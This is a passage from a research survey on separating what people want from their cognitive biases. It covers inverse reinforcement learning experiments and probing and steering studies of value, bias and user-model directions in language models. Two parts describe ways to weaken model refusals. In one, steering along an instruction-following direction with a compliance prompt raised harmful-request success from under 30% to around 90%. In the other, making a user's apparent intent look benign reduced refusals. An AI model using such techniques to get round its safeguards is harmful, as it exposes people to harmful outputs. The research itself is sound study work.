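| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
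| Assume the person is noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume the person is optimal, with an exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beats the better of the two fixed assumptions by about 10 points on average when some rewards are known, and by about 7 when none are. Most of the benefit is robustness. Assuming optimality works just as well for simulated people whose choices have no noise, probably because they usually end up at the best square, which reveals its location.

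The row for learning both parts from scratch is the most relevant to whether a network would separate wants from biases by itself. This learner had a separate component for each and plenty of behaviour to learn from, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It was still the best at predicting what the simulated people would do. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal walker's actions, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. So a network can predict well without separating wants from biases correctly, even when it has a component for each. In the versions that worked, the designers supplied both the separate components and an assumption about what belonged in each. A language model trained on ordinary text gets neither in this form.

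Using a neural planner also lost some of the reward. For the perfect walker, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the neural planner trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That holds for simulated people without noise, where the exact planner does better by about 9 points although it models none of their biases. With noisy simulated people it does worse by more than 40 points, so the conclusion depends on how erratic real people are.

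Later work removed much of this drawback by dropping the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to map behaviour directly to rewards, using examples where the rewards were known. It came close to the maximum score on the same benchmark for every kind of simulated person. In a robotics simulation, the method also inferred a pick-and-place task from gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. The method requires the people it is later applied to to behave like those in its training data. The network has no component for bias, so a system can correctly infer what people want from biased behaviour without a separate, built-in model of the bias. Probes could test whether the network learns such a model anyway.

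### When a bias reveals more than good sense

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan and colleagues found that people with certain biases are easier, provided the learner knows the bias. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines how a rational agent values a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

Here P is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount on the future. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases. Lowering γ gives myopia, for example, and distorting P gives optimism:

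believed probability ∝ true probability × exp(ω × value of the outcome)

With ω = 1, an optimist offered a fair coin toss between winning 1 and losing 1 believes the chance of winning is about 88%.

In one of their grids, the ice is slippery, falling into a hole gives a reward of −10, and two exits give rewards between 0 and 4. Near the hole, a rational walker moves away from it whichever exit is worth more, so an observer learns nothing from the move about what they want. An optimist with ω = 3.16 practically ignores the risk of falling and heads for the larger reward. They go up if the exits are worth 4 and 1, and down if the exits are worth 1 and 4. An observer who knows about the optimism, and thought the two cases equally likely, learns one bit from a single step.

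The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four equally likely sets of preferences, which take 2 bits to tell apart. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 0.01 bits because they behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted. In small random environments, every type of bias that Chan and colleagues tried was more informative than rationality at some setting, except one modelled on people's distorted perception of gains and losses.

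The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. A myopic walker heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see the larger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one. In some experiments, this kind of error left the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

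This gives a network a reason to represent biases if it is trained to work out what people want. The reason is weaker if the network is trained only to predict behaviour, as the learner that started from scratch showed.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

A cheaper option than modelling each bias is to estimate how reliable a person's choices are overall. Many methods use a rationality level β, and give the probability that someone chooses A over B as:

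P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

When the rationality level β is 0, a simulated person chooses at random, and at high β they almost always pick the option they value more. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted β by giving simulated people known rewards to pursue and measuring how well they did. Compared with a default of β = 1, the fitted value led to more accurate inferences about the rewards of myopic people and of people who attend only to the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference for optimists. The best β for an optimist changed with the rewards at stake, and the behavior of strong optimists didn't resemble noisy pursuit of any set of rewards.

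Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone values A one unit more than B but picks B by mistake, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns that choice a probability of 27% and treats it as weak evidence about the person's values. At β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake nearly rules out the person's true values.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real users, who steered through grids with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the learner's inferences from their steering but made little difference to its inferences from their easier choices between two routes. The study is tiny, and the experimenters told the users which rewards to pursue. A rationality level also captures very little about bias. A low β would make an assistant less sure that the man with insomnia wants pills, but it includes no information about forgotten bad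 nights.

Any model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match and grows as the model's predictions get worse. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest error possible. The proof constructs a person with strange habits at exactly the recorded actions and nowhere else, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

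Under a further condition, the error stays under control:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Under strong log-concavity, halving the divergence halves the bound. This condition roughly means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. In their simulations, however, which included myopia and overconfidence about control, small divergences went with small reward errors. They also recorded ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, and these people tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect piloting towards an imitation of these people.

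This fits with Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model can be worse than none, because assuming that a strongly biased person is noisily rational is a large error. But the bound does not overcome the impossibility theorem, because the learner still has to start with a model close to the person. Hong and colleagues also assume that, with the right model, the data would identify a single reward.

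### Towards real people and language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models in toy environments, and more recent work has only partly extended it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who overlook certain things on the road. Given the drivers' rewards, they recovered the attentional biases in scenes from real traffic, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving. In a simpler simulation, they also tried to model a driver who overlooks ice as one who likes driving on it. Even with adjustable noise and discounting, the best-fitting model of this kind drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. A preference can therefore fail to reproduce the behavior a bias causes when the researcher limits which preferences are allowed. The paper did not infer rewards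 and biases together or test the method on human drivers, and it leaves both to future work.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied real rather than simulated people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, with 52 crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method infers both a reward and how far ahead people plan in each situation. It predicted 65% of actions in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A network that simply imitated the participants did better than both methods, predicting 69% and 79%.

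Predicting better than the standard method doesn't show that the split is correct, and here there is no true reward to compare it with. Kim and colleagues looked for support in questionnaires instead. More anxious participants varied their planning depth less, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task scores. On the highway task, the measure the researchers related to impulsivity also changed considerably between training runs. The separation was part of the design, which gave planners of different depths a single shared reward.

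Real people may also lack the fixed wants built into every simulation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people rating AI answers often construct a preference on the spot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a person's behaviour stays the same over time, and studies how to infer rewards from someone still learning.

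In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained a language model using a separate rationality level, β, for each judgement instead of a single level for all of them. They simulated raters who preferred a biased answer three times out of four. A second language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and training gave suspect preferences a lower β. For example, if biased preferences get a weight of 0.1 and sound ones 0.9, three biased votes add up to 0.3 and are outweighed by one sound vote. On questions covering 29 biases, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a separate β for each judgement.

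The gain depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. Results improved by more than 80 points over fixed-β training for each of the 21 biases it identified with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge was consistently backwards, so people still helped define which answers counted as mistakes and which as preferences. Still, the judge was an ordinary language model with no special training for the task, and it could tell many biased answers from sound ones when asked. This is evidence that such models learn a lot about human error from text, though accurate answers don't show whether the model represents the error separately from what the person wants.

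## Directions for values and for cognitive biases inside language models

A language model's ability to recognise a biased judgement when asked doesn't show how it represents bias internally. Some researchers have looked inside models for directions that correspond to particular values, and others for directions that correspond to cognitive biases. Both kinds are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to establish what they represent and whether they concern the model's own behaviour or the people it has learned about.

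### Directions for values

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each foundation in 14 open models, whose internals anyone can download. Seven had been trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. For each foundation, the researchers calculated the difference in means between about 200 one-sentence scenarios and a comparison set about breaches of social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

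All five foundations were readable in all seven untuned models, but only weakly. In the median model, a post about authority scored higher on the authority direction than a comparison post 61% of the time. For loyalty, the figure was 56%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the same posts to pick the layer with the best separation. Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong for posts that real people wrote.

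Some foundations were also hard to tell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, posts about sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart on the direction that should distinguish them, while posts about loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. The classic version of the theory groups fairness with care, as concerns about individuals, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority than to care. This doesn't necessarily mean the models are wrong about people, since how the foundations cluster also varies between cultures.

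Steering along a foundation's direction steadily moved the model's answers to a moral questionnaire the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that one can change a single value, because success was judged only on the foundation being steered. Steering also shifted the models' stated politics and their answers to a different values questionnaire, roughly as expected from the links between morals and politics in people. This supports interpreting the directions as moral concerns, but it also means that changing one changes other things.

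A moral foundation may be too coarse a unit. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that care divides into finer features, including one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction usually had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself.

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including everyday wants such as rest and satiety as well as patriotism, equality and curiosity. For each value, they trained probes in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using abstract discussions of the value in which GPT-4o had scored each word's relevance to it. The probes also worked on descriptions of concrete events. One example is a story about children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, which a curiosity probe should pick up even though the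 story never uses the word "curiosity". In all six models, probes scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about the others.

However, a probe trained on these relevance labels could fail to distinguish wanting something from rejecting it. A story about a man who despises rest and works through the night is highly relevant to rest, so it could get the same score as a story about a man who longs for sleep. A probe for what a person wants would need training examples that vary the person's attitude while keeping the topic the same.

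Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' judgements about concrete events and their choices between concrete actions, but not their judgements about whether an abstract passage concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors". They also consider that the models may already have been nearly certain about the abstract passages, which would leave little room for steering to change the answer. The researchers had removed events on which the model was nearly certain from the concrete tests, so a fair comparison would apply the same filter to the abstract passages.

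### Values a model has and values it plays

A model can express a value without being asked to, or because a prompt tells it to act like someone who holds that value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two cases for the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

They collected 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and had models answer them with and without an instruction to hold a particular value. For each value, they took the difference in means between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't. This gave an "intrinsic" direction *v* from the uninstructed answers and a "prompted" direction *u* from the instructed ones. To isolate what is unique to the intrinsic direction, they removed its overlap with the prompted one:

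v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u

For example, if v were (3, 1) and u were (2, 0), the overlap would be (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 1). The table shows how much steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along each direction raised its score for the relevant value on a six-point questionnaire, averaged over the ten values.

| Direction added | English | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 |
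| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 |

The intrinsic direction depends heavily on the part it shares with the prompted one. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. When the researchers reduced the directions to two dimensions, the shared parts roughly reproduced this circle, while the unshared parts showed no such pattern.

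The prompted direction still worked well without the part it shared with the intrinsic direction. The difference between the two directions was similar for all ten values, so Han and colleagues suspected that it represented following instructions in general. They tested this by steering models along the average difference while asking for harmful information with a prompt that urged them to comply. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 27% to 89% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 13% to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Value directions found by prompting, such as by telling a model to value security, therefore also contain a good deal of general instruction-following.

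The overlap also makes it harder to distinguish modelling a value from having one. If a model uses some of the same internal features for its default values and for the values of a character it plays, finding an active "benevolence" direction won't show whether the benevolence is the model's or the character's.

### When one kind of goodness leaks into another

A direction can be readable and affect behaviour while also carrying information about something else. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 68 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and gave each action versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated how moral the actions were, and another rated how grammatical the sentences were. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

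Some models gave sentences lower grammar ratings when they described immoral acts. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave an average of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. Grammatical errors had almost no effect on the models' moral ratings.

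The researchers found the same pattern with prices. They placed an object, such as a watch, in the background of a good or bad deed and asked the models to estimate the object's economic value. Qwen's estimates correlated 0.73 with its moral ratings of the deeds and only 0.24 with the objects' actual prices. In a larger open model, Mistral-Small-24B, morality affected the price ratings somewhat but not the grammar ratings.

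Qwen's activations showed the leak too. At one layer, the positions of the sentences along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. Cho and colleagues then removed the morality direction *d*, scaled to length 1, from the activation *x* while the model was rating:

x − (d · x) d

They also tried subtracting twice this amount, which reverses the moral component instead of removing it. Both interventions brought Qwen's grammar ratings closer to human ones. Intervening on the moral direction also raised the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information was therefore probably interfering with the other judgements, not just present alongside them.

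The problem may be less serious in more capable models. Morality did not significantly affect the grammar ratings given by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old. But outsiders can't inspect these models' activations. The nearest available substitutes are embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, and those from OpenAI and Google did mix morality with grammar. A model could therefore give good answers even if its representations mix the two, provided later parts of the network correct for the mixing.

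A similar leak between wants and mistakes would matter more than one between morals and grammar. Like "ungrammatical", "mistaken" is a negative judgement. Suppose the man with insomnia wants to sleep less so he can play video games at night, and a model rates this want as bad. If that rating leaks into the model's measure of error, the model will treat the want as a mistake and try to correct him. The grammar experiment doesn't show that this happens, but an experiment with the same design would detect it.

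### Directions for biases

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find and use directions for cognitive biases. It groups biases into four families: judgement biases, such as anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy; information-processing biases, which make a choice depend on how the options are presented; social biases, such as stereotyping; and response biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, then steered the models away from the bias directions. They also checked whether steering worsened results on 25 other benchmarks.

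| Family | Probe accuracy | Reduction in biased answers | Change in Qwen's other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 99.8% | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 98.2% | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Social | 93.9% | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response | 99.2% | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Llama's other abilities fell by less than a point on average. The result initially looks strong, since every family has a readable direction and removing it has a useful effect.

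The probes are less impressive than their accuracy suggests because they distinguish between prompts rather than between biased and unbiased answers. In the first version of the experiment, the unbiased condition included an instruction to think carefully, and the probes scored over 99% by detecting that instruction. Huang and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the prompts so that both conditions contained advice. For response biases, they told the model in one prompt that items listed first may deserve closer consideration, and in the other that order is no guide to quality. This is an improvement, but the labels still record only which advice the model read. The best layer for detecting social bias in Llama was the second of 80, which suggests that the probe may be picking up the wording.

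A more serious problem with the steering result is that random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more. A direction from one family worked about as well on the other families as on its own. So most of the reduction probably comes from disturbing the model at all, perhaps because any disturbance weakens its habitual answers. Huang and colleagues interpret the transfer between families as a sign that the directions capture something broad about bias. That is possible, but if so, the learned directions should have reduced bias much more than the random ones did.

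A narrower study gives better evidence about one bias. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, asked four models 100 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine showing an irrelevant number. In one example, the true answer is 27 days and the machine shows either 15 or 49. The models chose from nine options that included the true answer and both anchors. The researchers measured how far the correct option was ahead:

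m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option

They compared this lead with the lead when they replaced the number with a row of Xs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a high anchor cut the lead by 7.1 on average and a low anchor by 3.7. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 1.4 for a high anchor and 0.8 for a low one.

Owusu and colleagues then estimated which parts of the network carry this effect and checked their estimates by patching. They kept a small selection of the network as it was in the run without the anchor and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. If the selection carries the effect, the correct option should regain its lead. Their score approaches 1 when a small selection restores the whole lead. The best method for choosing connections between components scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the corresponding method for choosing whole components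 scored 0.60 to 0.71. Some advantage is unsurprising because connections are a finer unit, but no small group of components explained the effect equally well.

About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a selection found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Selections transferred less reliably between a model and its instruction-tuned version. In Qwen2.5-7B, a selection of 5% of the connections recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect when Owusu and colleagues had found it in that model, but 29% when they had found it in the tuned version. Developers would have to recheck any repair after further training.

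The experiment compares prompts that contain a number with prompts that don't, so the same connections might also carry useful numbers from a prompt to an answer. If they do, blocking them would reduce anchoring by making the model ignore its instructions about quantities. A test with relevant numbers could show whether this happens. The result also suggests that comparing directions may not be enough to tell whether biases are separate from values, because at least one bias seems to depend on how information moves through the network.

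### A model's biases and a person's

All of these bias experiments examine errors in the model's own answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gives a good reason not to use those errors as a stand-in for human ones, which would assume that a model trained on human text has absorbed human habits.

Kraishan tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3, on 30 management decisions covering six classic biases. Each decision had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the models answered on a scale of numbered options. The bias score is:

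s = k × (average option when triggered − average option when neutral) / (number of options − 1)

The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model shifts in the same direction as people. For example, if people would move up an 11-option scale, a model that moves from option 6 to option 8 scores 0.2, and one that moves from option 6 to option 4 scores −0.2.

Only anchoring clearly affected the models the way it affects people. On framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan), all seven models leaned the opposite way from people. With only five decisions per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. Availability, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind, had no clear effect. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably reduce any of these effects. None of the seven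 models is among the newest, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are more recent than any model in which the studies above looked for directions.

If models overcorrect for tricks they have learned to recognise, they may represent the human bias quite accurately without sharing it. Kraishan's data can't show whether overcorrection is the reason. Either way, a direction found by comparing a model's own answers under two framings could be the reverse of the human bias. An assistant that used its own reaction to predict whether the man with insomnia would respond more favourably to "works on half of nights" or "fails on half of nights" might pick the wrong one.

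Models don't simply copy the biases of the person they are talking to. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) put a message from a biased user before a decision problem and measured how biased the model's decision became. They tested all 81 pairings of nine user biases with the same nine decision biases, using 24,300 messages across eight older models. In six of the models, the bias was larger in magnitude after a biased message than with no earlier message.

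A comparison with neutral messages shows that the bias in the user's message was mostly not responsible for the increase in the model's bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one, so both kinds of message increased the bias, but the biased one increased it less. Without the neutral messages, the rise from 0.350 to 0.401 would have looked like an effect of the user's bias. In five of the eight models, the bias was smaller after biased messages than after neutral ones by a statistically significant amount.

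A user's bias also didn't tend to produce the same bias in the model. For example, an overconfident planner didn't make a model's plans more optimistic than other biased users did. Weerasekara and colleagues didn't examine activations, so the models may well have represented each user's bias without adopting it. Their results do show that a model's answers are poor evidence of the user's errors.

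The studies of values have a milder version of this problem. The questionnaires measure what a model expresses about itself, while the Reddit posts and the stories about children with diaries come closer to testing whether it recognises values in other people. But the labels on those posts and stories only describe what the text is about, and someone can write about loyalty without wanting to be loyal.

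### Measuring wants and errors together

None of these studies measures the overlap between a value direction and a bias direction in the same model, though the materials for doing so already exist. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, researchers have found directions for moral foundations and for Schwartz's values, documented a leak from morality into grammar, and mapped the model's anchoring pathways.

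A first experiment could test only the model's own behaviour. It would steer Qwen along its ten value directions and measure whether anchoring changes, then block the anchoring pathways and measure whether Qwen's answers to the values questionnaire change. If each intervention affected only its own target, one could change the model's values and its anchoring independently. The experiment would need few resources, but it would not show how the model represents people.

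The design by Cho and colleagues is a better template for that. Researchers would write short stories in which a person's want and error vary independently. For example, a man buys a supplement because he wants either to sleep or to build muscle, and he either keeps an accurate diary of its effects or remembers only the good days. Some of the wants should be ones that many people disapprove of, such as staying up to gamble, to test whether disapproval affects the measure of error. One group of people would rate how much each character wants something, and another would rate how mistaken the character is. Their ratings would provide both the baseline and the normative assumption about what counts as a mistake.

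The researcher would then find a want direction and an error direction using half of the topics, and test them on the other half to check that neither depends on the topic. In the new stories, the want and error scores should correlate no more strongly than the human ratings of wants and errors do.

To interpret the angle between the want and error directions, one can find the want direction twice, from separate sets of stories, and use the similarity between the two versions as a baseline. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the two versions of the want direction have a similarity of 0.9, while want and error have 0.3, the overlap between want and error is modest. If the two versions only reach 0.3, the measurement is too noisy to support any conclusion.

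A steering experiment would need the control that greatly weakened the result in *CogBias*, which is to steer with random directions of the same length. Suppose that subtracting the error direction lowers the model's rating of how mistaken the man is by 3 points and its rating of how much he wants to sleep by 1. Selectivity, the ratio of the two, is 3. If random directions lower the ratings by 2.5 and 0.5, the error direction accounts for only the remaining 0.5 in each case, and selectivity falls to 1. The experiment should also check that steering doesn't change the model's answer about whether the supplement works.

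Even a clean result might not have applied to real users, because the stories spell out what the character wants and where he goes wrong. A user asking about a supplement rarely states either. A model may also represent the person it is talking to differently from a character it is reading about.

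## What a model records about its user

Users rarely state what they want or where they are mistaken, so an assistant has to infer both from what they write. Its user model is everything it has inferred about a user, as represented in its activations.

A model's representation of its user is hard to study because it can be wrong. If a probe trained on people's real ages classifies a 50-year-old user as a teenager, the probe may have misread the model, or the model may have represented the user as a teenager. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) address this problem by comparing activations with the model's "revealed beliefs", the assumptions about the user that show in its answers. For example, a model that gives a Tokyo address when asked about renewing a driving licence reveals a belief that the user lives in Japan, whether or not that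 is true.

### A user in 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) elicit a model's beliefs about its user by asking it multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender and income, and two are the user's emotional state and the complexity of their reasoning. The other six concern what users want and how they treat the answers they get.

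| Attribute | Options |
|---|---|
| Intent | benign, adversarial |
| Trust in AI | sceptical, trusting |
| Tolerance of AI errors | low, high |
| Interaction style | transactional, conversational, hostile |
| Truth-seeking | truth-seeking, confirmation-seeking, persuasion-seeking |
| Preferred evidence | anecdotal, intuitive, empirical, theoretical |

Intent is a crude summary of what someone wants. Trust and tolerance of errors are close to credulity, and seeking confirmation is itself a bias. So if a model represents a user's aims and weaknesses separately, this list has a fair chance of showing it.

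The researchers first show the model a conversation followed by a question such as "Which best describes this user's intent?" and record the probability it gives each option. They repeat this with different wordings and option orders, and treat the average, b, as the model's belief.

Next, they run the model on the conversation alone and take its activation h at one layer, about 4,000 numbers. This run is the "teacher". A matrix A compresses the activation into a user vector of 128 numbers:

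v = A h

A second copy of the model, the "student", sees the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Another matrix, B, writes the user vector into the student's residual stream at the same layer:

new activation = student's activation + B v

The student then answers. Since it has never seen the conversation, anything it gets right about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers. Both copies of the model are frozen, so training adjusts only A and B. It minimises the KL divergence between the belief b and the student's answer s:

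loss = sum over options of b × log(b / s)

If the model assigns "benign" a probability of 80% after reading the conversation and the student assigns it 50%, the loss is about 0.19. The loss is zero when they agree. Nobody labels the users at any point, so nobody checks whether the beliefs are true.

Compressing the full activation into a user vector loses little information about the model's top answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the user vector recovered the model's top answer 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes on the full activation and 41% for probes on random vectors.

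Holmov and colleagues steered a belief by taking the difference in means between the user vectors of two groups, for example trusting users minus sceptical ones, and adding it to the model through B. They did this for 86 pairs of options. The table compares how often the model's answer flipped under this method and under ordinary steering on the full activation.

| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
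|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

These are best cases, because the researchers chose, for each method, the steering strength that flipped the most answers while the model could still answer. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the strengths they tried on Llama went up to 1.9 times the average length of the activation, which is a very large change. Training also selected B for its ability to make a student answer correctly without a conversation. B may therefore affect the answers through a mechanism that the model doesn't use when it reads a real conversation, which is the kind of case Liu and Chen warn about.

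Steering also changed beliefs it wasn't aimed at. In Llama, the other 12 attributes flipped 37% of the time on average. Holmov and colleagues call the intervention "substantially more selective" for its target, whose flip rate of 78% is about twice that. The selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues is stricter because it divides the intended effect by the sum of the others, which gives 78 / (12 × 37), or about 0.18. Some of the movement is probably general disturbance, since random vectors flip answers too, but subtracting 13 points from every figure raises the score only to 0.23. These vectors can be used to read and change the model's beliefs about a user, but not independently of one another.

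### Good intentions and trust on one axis

In all three models, four of the steering directions moved the user vector almost the same way: from adversarial to benign, from sceptical to trusting, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from hostile to conversational. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees. Two random directions in 128 dimensions would rarely have a similarity above 0.2.

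Taken at face value, this counts against separability. A model with one axis for all four cannot represent a user as both well-meaning and sceptical. If the man with insomnia read a decent trial and started asking harder questions, he would move along the axis towards someone trying to misuse the assistant. Holmov and colleagues suggest that models use the axis to classify users and adjust their own safety behaviour. They found that shifting a user's apparent intent towards benign made Llama refuse less often.

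The mix of conversations used to compute the user vectors could also explain this. Of roughly 58,000 conversations, about 27,000 were real chats and about 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which the researchers added because such users are rare in ordinary data. Adversarial prompts probably differ from ordinary chats in several of these attributes, and a difference in means can't separate attributes that occur together.

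The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose a model stores intent along a direction *i* and trust along a perpendicular direction *t* of the same length. Half of the users are benign and half are trusting, but 82% of the trusting users are benign, compared with 18% of the sceptical ones. Then:

trusting average − sceptical average = t + (0.82 − 0.18) i = t + 0.64 i
benign average − adversarial average = i + 0.64 t

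The cosine between these two is (0.64 + 0.64) / (1 + 0.64²), which is 0.91, so perpendicular directions can produce the published figure. Whether they did depends on how often the four answers occurred together. Holmov and colleagues report only how common each answer was, though anyone could calculate the overlap from their data. The agreement between the three models doesn't help settle this, because all three read the same conversations.

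Within a model, all user vectors point in roughly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9 to the average user vector. Subtracting one group's average from another's cancels this common direction, so what all users share, at least, doesn't explain the similarity.

The other problem is that multiple-choice questions get an answer even when the text offers little evidence for one. An attempt to trick a model into writing something harmful, for example, contains plenty of evidence about the writer's intent but almost none about their tolerance of errors. The appendix reports the entropy of the answers as a measure of uncertainty, where 0 is certainty and 1 is an even split. In at least one of the models, it was 0.89 for trust and 0.96 for tolerance of errors. With two options, these correspond to probabilities of about 69% and 31% for trust, and 62% and 38% for tolerance of errors.

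Even those figures may make the beliefs look better than they are. The researchers also checked how often the differently worded questions led to the same answer. For intent, agreement was above 90% in every model. Averaged over all attributes, it was between 72% and 78%, compared with the 69% expected from tossing a coin for each of the four versions of a two-option question. A model that always picked option A would also end up near an even split, because the options rotate, even though it had no belief about the user's tolerance.

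The labels don't reflect this uncertainty. Holmov and colleagues sorted users into groups by the model's top answer, and in their steering test they allowed conversations where the two options were as close as 52.5% and 47.5%. Trust and tolerance were also the easiest attributes to steer in all three models, with 86% to 100% of answers flipping, as one would expect of answers that started close to 50%.

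With so little information, a model may fall back on its general impression of the user. "Benign", "trusting" and "conversational" are each the more favorable option, and Cho and colleagues showed that moral disapproval can affect ratings of unrelated qualities such as grammar. On this reading, the shared axis mostly represents approval of the user.

Choi and colleagues had a related difficulty with gender, which should be simpler. When they asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the character was almost always female, so the request had distorted the model's belief about the user. They found two requests that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, but none that worked for the 70-billion-parameter model or for other attributes. Beliefs about a user's tolerance of AI errors are probably at least as easy to distort.

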